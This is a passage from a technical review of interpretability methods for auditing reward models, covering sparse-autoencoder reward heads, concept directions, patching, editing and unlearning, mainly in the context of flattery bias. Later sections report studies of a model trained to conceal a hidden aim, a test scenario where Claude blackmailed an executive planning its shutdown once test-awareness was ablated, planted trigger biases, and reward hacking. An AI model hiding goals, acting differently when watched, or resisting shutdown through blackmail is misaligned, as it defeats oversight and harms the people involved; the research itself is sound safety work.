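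Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model itself. They cut a Llama model off at its middle layer, passed the last token's vector through an autoencoder's encoder, and trained a linear head on the resulting features. With $z_i$ as the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ as its weight, the score is

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

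Each term in the sum is a readout of one feature's contribution to the score. Setting that feature to zero would remove exactly that term from the score, because the only step after the features is the sum. Readouts and interventions therefore agree at this level by design, though they could still disagree about the components that compute the features.

Zhang and colleagues then intervened on the feature most associated with safe responses, multiplying its weight $w_i$ by a constant $k$. Scores rose for preferred responses to safety prompts and hardly changed elsewhere. Multiplying the weight changes each score by $(k-1)w_i z_i$, so it must have an effect wherever the feature is active. The experiment therefore tested whether the feature is active mainly on safe responses to safety prompts, and the result suggests that it is.

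The feature names are less reliable than the arithmetic. GPT-4o wrote them after reading texts that activated each feature. One feature with a positive weight is named "ethical considerations", but the texts listed for it include a stock closing line inviting further questions. If such lines often activate the feature, the model may be rewarding politeness rather than ethical content. Adding and removing the closing line would test this.

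The design didn't reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained the version with 4.3 billion parameters on Skywork's preference data, and it scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for the Skywork model that Nadaf studied. Replacing the autoencoder's encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. These results make the design attractive for new reward models, but they can't explain how an existing one such as Skywork works.

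Another design change is to add an *information bottleneck*, which compresses the model's internal vector during training. A penalty $\beta$ limits the information that gets through, in the hope that irrelevant features will be lost first. In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla trained autoencoders on the vectors just before and just after the bottleneck in safety reward models. The spurious features they tracked disappeared completely, but features relevant to safety also weakened. Even with the best value of $\beta$, these models scored lower on average on RewardBench than standard reward models.

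Varying $\beta$ is an intervention on training, whereas looking for features afterwards is a readout. Compression lowered the benchmark score, but the weakened safety features may not be the cause, because compression changes many features at once. Restoring those features after the bottleneck and measuring the score again would test whether they caused the drop.

### ArmoRM's named outputs

ArmoRM's 19 outputs already have names, so it appears to need none of these methods. An informal audit in 2026 used a readout of these outputs on unedited text to test whether each one alone could pick the response that people preferred. Only one passed on 800 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Seventeen passed on RewardBench, and 18 passed on HelpSteer2, a set of responses with human ratings for five qualities.

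An output passed if it was right on at least 65% of pairs, so the 18 that failed could still have been better than chance. One was right on 61% of the 800 pairs, well above chance for a sample of that size. The helpfulness output was right on only 43%, but this isn't necessarily a fault, because people often prefer a refusal when the request is harmful, and an output that measures helpfulness should rate a refusal low.

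A more serious problem is that the audit discusses outputs for engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, none of which is among the 19 objectives that Wang and colleagues list. It also labels the only output that passed on the Anthropic data "readability", but ArmoRM's readability objective applies to code. Wrong names would undermine the audit's claims about what particular outputs measure, though not its counts of 1, 17 and 18.

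Five of the names do match real objectives, which Wang and colleagues took from the original HelpSteer dataset. For these, the audit used pairs of HelpSteer2 responses that differed clearly in one rated quality and little in the other four. The verbosity output identified the more verbose response in 95% of 200 pairs. It had agreed with people's overall preference in only 39% of the Anthropic pairs, so an output can measure the quality it is named after and still predict preferences badly. This result doesn't show how much ArmoRM's final score depends on verbosity, because the gate and the verbosity penalty come between that output and the score.

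### Concept directions against text probes

Nadaf also tested directions and text on Skywork, and the results conflict. For each of six concepts, Nadaf averaged the activation differences between paired positive and negative examples and scaled the result to length 1. The readout is the cosine between this direction and $w_r$. For the intervention, Nadaf added between −2 and 2 units of the direction to the last token's residual stream and fitted a line to the changes in score.

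| Concept | Cosine with $w_r$ | Points per unit added | Points divided by cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The two measurements rank the concepts identically, a rank correlation of 1, whereas component attribution and patching averaged −0.26 on the same model. But the agreement probably follows from where Nadaf added the direction. The library extracts and adds concept directions at the final layer unless the user chooses another, and Nadaf doesn't report choosing one. At the final layer, only the normalisation and the reward head remain. With the normalisation scale $s$ fixed and its gains left out, adding $\alpha$ units of a direction $v$ changes the score by

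$$\Delta r = \frac{\alpha\, w_r \cdot v}{s} = \alpha\,\frac{\lVert w_r \rVert}{s}\,\cos(v, w_r).$$

The slope is then the cosine multiplied by a constant, so the rankings have to match. The last column of the table is nearly constant, as expected. An earlier layer would normally give more varied ratios, because later components would process the six directions differently. On ArmoRM the ratios vary by a factor of about two and the rank correlation is only about 0.75, perhaps because Nadaf measured the cosines against the averaged output direction instead of each prompt's exact direction.

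All six directions raise Skywork's score, including those for agreement, verbosity and confidence. But when Nadaf edits the text, Skywork gives lower scores to flattering agreement with a false claim, to answers three or four times as long with the same content, and to an authoritative tone in place of a hedged one.

Nadaf addresses only the first contradiction, suggesting that Skywork rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. This explanation is plausible, because agreeing with a true statement and agreeing with a false one are different behaviours. It would also fit the difficulty Fein and colleagues had removing bad agreement without losing good agreement. But it can't explain why confidence and hedging, which should be near opposites, both raise the score.

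The way Nadaf built the directions offers a better explanation. Let $\bar\delta$ be the average difference between a concept's positive and negative examples at the final layer, so that $v = \bar\delta / \lVert \bar\delta \rVert$. Then

$$w_r \cdot v = \frac{1}{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert}\,\mathbb{E}\big[w_r \cdot h_{\text{pos}} - w_r \cdot h_{\text{neg}}\big].$$

Apart from normalisation, the expectation is the average score gap between the positive and negative examples, so a positive cosine means little more than that Skywork scored the positive examples higher. Confidence and hedging can both have positive cosines if, for example, the confident texts were clearer than their counterparts and the hedged texts were more accurate than theirs. On this reading, the direction experiment and the text probes are both small tests of which texts Skywork scores higher, and they used different texts.

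A change in wording also moves the final vector along many directions at once. Suppose a more confident tone adds one unit of the confidence direction, which raises the score by 0.77 points, but also makes the answer look unsupported, which lowers the score by 3 points. The confident version then scores 2.23 points lower, although adding the confidence direction alone would raise the score.

Chance could explain the conflict too. Nadaf used three pairs for length and two each for confidence and sycophancy, and reported Cohen's $d$, the average score difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. With two pairs, $d$ mostly reflects how similar the two differences are. Differences of −1.0 and −1.4 points give a $d$ of −4.2, and so do −0.10 and −0.14. If Nadaf used the ordinary sample standard deviation, t-tests on the Skywork results give p-values of about 0.08 for sycophancy,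 0.19 for length and 0.21 for confidence.

The confidence result is the most doubtful, because larger tests of related models suggest the opposite. Fein and colleagues found that, among questions Skywork V2 Llama ranked correctly, the model preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the hedged one in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. Nadaf's result could still be right for version 0.2, because Fein and colleagues tested a later version and a direct answer isn't quite the same as an authoritative one. The length result has more support, since all three V2 models also penalised expanded solutions.

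A few hundred pairs per concept, made with RATE's double rewriting and scored by version 0.2, would show whether the conflict is real. Nadaf could build each direction from half the pairs and compare its effect with the score gaps in the other half. Adding the directions at a middle layer as well would make the intervention informative, because later components could then respond.

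## Which method supports which safety claim about a reward model

An auditor who suspects that a reward model rewards flattery could make any of five claims, and good evidence for one may not support another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it | What gives false comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model represents flattery | A readout that works on new texts and passes controls | Sensitive readouts fail at every layer | A probe that detects something correlated with flattery |
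| The score depends on flattery | Edits to the text or to a validated feature | Many edits leave the score almost unchanged | A flattery direction that aligns with $w_r$ |
| This component carries the dependence | Patching between matched texts, with its scope stated | Flattery has the same effect with the component patched and its backups disabled | A large direct attribution, or a successful edit |
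| Editing the component will remove the dependence | The edit itself, retested | Flattery still raises the score, or does so again after more training | A large patching effect |
| The score doesn't depend on flattery | Varied text edits, with a margin of error | One repeatable exception | A single ablation with no effect |

### Showing that the model represents flattery

A readout is enough here, provided the auditor rules out simpler explanations. For example, a probe trained on flattering and neutral responses may have learned to detect exclamation marks instead of flattery. The auditor can check this by testing the probe on flattering responses without exclamation marks and neutral responses that contain them.

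A failed readout is weaker evidence, because another readout might succeed. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) searched the language model Minerva-7B for knowledge it leaves out of its answers. In every band of layers, the Jacobian lens found two to four more suppressed tokens than the logit lens. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, for example, the Jacobian lens found 25 and the logit lens found 21. An auditor using only the logit lens would have missed some of these tokens.

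A reward model must detect flattery to penalise it as well as to reward it, so showing that a model represents flattery can't distinguish a bias from a safeguard.

### Showing that the score depends on it

To test for dependence, the auditor must vary the amount of flattery and see whether the score changes. The most direct way is to edit the text, using double rewriting as in RATE to limit side effects. The result applies only to the kind of flattery in the edits. For example, a model might ignore praise for the user's question but reward agreement with the user's mistakes.

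Changing a feature inside the model is also informative if the feature represents flattery. Flattering edits to the text should activate it, unrelated edits shouldn't, and changing it should move the score in the same direction as the text edits.

Nadaf's library flags a concept as a hacking risk if its direction aligns well with $w_r$ and researchers already know that models can exploit the concept. This alignment can't show that the reward depends on the concept, because it doesn't measure how a flattering edit changes the reward. On Skywork, the alignment conflicted with the results of Nadaf's own small text tests for agreement and verbosity.

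### Showing that a component carries the dependence

Let $y_1$ be a flattering response and $y_0$ a neutral version whose tokens line up with it. The share of flattery's effect that passes through component $c$ is

$$\text{share}(c) = \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_1; c \leftarrow y_0)}{r(y_1) - r(y_0)}.$$

If flattery raises the score from 5 to 8, and replacing the component's output with its output from the neutral version lowers the score to 6, patching removes two thirds of the increase. The auditor should report this share with the model, component, token positions, replacement values, output metric and direction of patching, because all of them can change it.

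Direct attribution can shorten the search by showing which components directly change the score in response to flattery, but it can miss an earlier component that detects the flattery.

Researchers often try to confirm where a model encodes something by editing that location and checking that the model's behaviour changes as expected. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that a successful edit is very little evidence that the location is right. They used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Alpaca-7B that seemed to encode truthfulness. Adding a "truthful" direction to these heads made the model's answers more truthful. Doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, which made the chosen heads look like the right location.

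Wang and Veitch then used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the chosen heads worked about as well as editing all the heads, but so did many edits to random heads. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these edits matched the edit to all the heads, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy. The earlier difference came from a poor editing method.

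A trained edit can control a behaviour through a part of the model that normally has little to do with it. Patching between matched texts is better evidence of a component's normal role, because it inserts an output that the component produces on one of the texts rather than one optimised to change the behaviour.

### Showing that an edit will remove the dependence

Even a correctly identified component may be a poor place to make a change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, completed correctly. To locate each fact, they added noise to the subject's name, restored the original activations of five neighbouring MLPs at a time, and measured how much of the lost probability came back (the tracing effect). For example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" as the Space Needle's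 city from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a group of layers raised it to 0.46, the tracing effect would be about 0.5.

They then used ROME, a method that changes one MLP's output weights, to make the model give a chosen false answer. If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should have been easier to change there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success at that layer was −0.13, and it was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

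ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little where success varied more. Across four editing methods and five editing tasks, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of the tasks was erasing a fact, which is the closest of the five to removing a bias.

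Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing finds where a fact's information is present during a run, while an edit can succeed at any layer that can override that information. Their tracing method was itself an intervention, so replacing readouts with patching wouldn't remove this mismatch.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, challenged the assumption that localisation helps with unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found conditions under which it does help. They retrained selected parts of three language models to change facts such as which sport an athlete plays. Selecting components by their effect on the output often worked no better than retraining the whole model. Selecting the MLPs that look up the fact, before later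 components turn it into an answer, made the old answers less likely to return when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions or retrained the model on half of the edited facts.

For facts about athletes, Guo and colleagues used a readout to find the lookup layers, choosing those where a probe's accuracy at naming the sport rose quickly. For other kinds of facts, they patched the paths between components. Both approaches examine an intermediate step, which may be why they worked better than measuring effects on the output alone. When they edited every athlete in one sport, though, most selections of components performed about equally. By analogy, editing the components that detect flattery might work better than editing the late MLPs that turn the detection into a score, but this needs testing on a reward model.

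In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) taught two language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the personal details of invented people. They knew in advance which weights would hold each group's details, because training on a group could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Three existing unlearning methods barely distinguished the right weights from the others. On email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise method scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

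When Boglioni and colleagues restricted a simple unlearning method to the weights that held the information, fewer email addresses resurfaced after further training than with any existing method. For numerical details, the best existing method did equally well. Correct localisation can therefore make an edit last, at least when training has confined the information to known weights, which ordinary reward-model training doesn't do.

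*Where Identity Lives* (2026) reports a success without such confinement in models that process both images and text. It combined causal tracing with weight transplants and interference tests, and the MLPs it selected were important for removing one person's identity without damaging other knowledge.

A correct localisation can also become outdated. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and tracked which components mattered for each task. Many important components changed during training, even on a task the model already performed with over 85% accuracy. Attention components changed much more than MLPs. An auditor would need to repeat the localisation whenever a developer retrains the reward model.

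The retest of a flattery edit should include forms of flattery that weren't used to design the edit. It should also include sincere agreement, which the model should keep rewarding. Fein and colleagues' sycophancy correction, for example, also reduced agreement with users who were right.

### Showing that the score doesn't depend on flattery

An ablation that leaves the reward model's score unchanged is poor evidence that the score doesn't depend on flattery, because backup components may have restored the score. Editing the flattery out of the text avoids this problem because it also changes the input to the backup components.

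But opposite effects can cancel. *CAFÉ* (2025), which tests whether a model has really unlearned a feature, constructed a case where the feature had two large effects on the output, +0.53 through one channel and −0.50 through another. The total of 0.03 would suggest that the output barely depended on the feature. Flattery could similarly raise a reward by making a response seem warm and lower it by making the response seem insincere. These effects might balance on factual questions but not on requests for feedback on a poem, so the auditor should report results separately for each kind of prompt.

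No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, so the claim has to be a bound on the effect's size. Suppose flattering edits to 400 responses change the score by 0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, an advantage of 0.2 points would raise a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 55%, which the auditor may consider acceptable.

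Rare exceptions are harder to rule out. If none of 400 randomly chosen prompts shows a large effect, up to about 0.75% of all prompts could still show one, at 95% confidence. Training a language model may involve such prompts thousands of times, and the reward model could reinforce flattery each time.

### What readouts do better

Text edits and patches test only the properties an auditor has already thought of. Readouts can reveal concepts that nobody was looking for. They also leave the model undisturbed and use little enough compute to run on every input.

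In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to audit a language model with a hidden aim. The lens decodes activations into words the model may be about to use. Other researchers had taught this model that reward models have certain biases, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, and had trained it to satisfy those biases and conceal that it was doing so.

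At the start of the model's answers, "reward" and "bias" were among the Jacobian lens's top 25 tokens. They appeared on requests that involved one of the biases, on questions about the model itself, and on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word in either position where the Jacobian lens had shown them.

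The audit was easier than a real one because the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have had to notice the two unusual words among other top tokens, most of which were ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "chat". The result supports only the claim that the model represents these concepts, because Gurnee and colleagues report no test in which they removed the two directions and checked whether chocolate disappeared from the recipes.

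In another case, Gurnee and colleagues did follow up a readout with an intervention. In a test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 in 180 runs to 13. The lens had shown that the model recognised the scenario as artificial, and the ablation gave evidence that this recognition was one reason it had not attempted blackmail.

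This example strongly supports the view that only interventions count, because the words in the lens might not have influenced the model's decision. But the ablation, which removed 28 directions at every token position, may have disrupted other processing. Removing 28 unrelated directions would show how much. A large effect can mislead, as with Nadaf's misaligned patches and Wang and Veitch's edits to random heads. In Minerva-7B, erasing a direction associated with a false statement made 3 of 25 answers worse. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* concludes that the Jacobian lens is more useful for diagnosis than for intervention.

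Readouts are therefore best suited to screening, but they can produce many false alarms. Gurnee and colleagues also compared a simple score from the Jacobian lens with a readout that takes more compute and describes activations in sentences. Among about 94,000 positions from audits of Claude Opus 4.6, the sentence readout flagged 198 where the model seemed to recognise a test without saying so. The lens score separated these from a sample of the other positions with an AUC of 0.853, where 0.5 is chance. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the 198 would also flag about 24,000 other positions. An auditor would need further tests to find the real cases among all the flagged positions.

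### From the reward model to the trained policy

None of the five claims shows what a *policy*, the language model that learns from the reward, will do after training. With the penalty for moving away from the original policy $\pi_0$, the policy that maximises the training objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Adding $\Delta$ points for flattery to otherwise equal responses multiplies the odds of a flattering response by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. Suppose a policy initially flatters in 1% of its responses and the reward model adds 0.5 points for flattery. The optimal policy would flatter 60% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$, but only 2.7% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, and it can't reinforce flattery that the policy never produces. An audit of the reward model could at best estimate $\Delta$.

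A policy can also acquire a property that the reward model doesn't favour. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that reward models with no preference for the word "AI" in matched pairs could still amplify it when used to select the best of several responses, because the responses containing it were better overall.

*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) measured how much of a planted bias passed from reward model to policy. The preference data favoured a distinctive response whenever a document contained a trigger. The trigger raised the reward for that response by 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another. The corresponding effects in the trained policies were about 0.08 and 0.12, or 17% to 23% as large. The exact percentages depend on how the two effects are scaled, but the results are hard to reconcile with Nadaf's statement that policies inherit a reward model's preferences exactly.

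A small bias in training can still change a model's behavior on other tasks in unexpected ways. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained language models on mathematics questions with a bias towards answer option A. Several then chose A more often on questions from other subjects. On one test prompt with a harmful option, the most susceptible model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose that option in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B. This is only one prompt, but an audit of rewards for mathematics answers wouldn't have predicted the harmful choice.

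The result may also depend on which policy a developer pairs with the reward model. Fein and colleagues warn that a reward model biased towards the writing style of its base model could give inflated scores to a policy from the same model family.

A researcher can test whether fixing a reward model changes the policy by training the same policy with the original and the edited version. *BiasReducer* (2026) does this with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The two runs in each comparison share their starting weights, prompts, penalty and training schedule, and differ only in the reward head. Claude Sonnet 5 then rates the responses for quality and separately checks them for unnecessary length, unsupported confidence and sycophancy.

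The evaluation uses 100 new prompts, which is enough to detect large changes but not small ones. If 30% of each policy's responses were sycophantic, the difference between the two rates would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, assuming independent samples. The experiment edits the reward head, so it doesn't test whether editing a component that ranks highly by attribution or patching would improve the policy.
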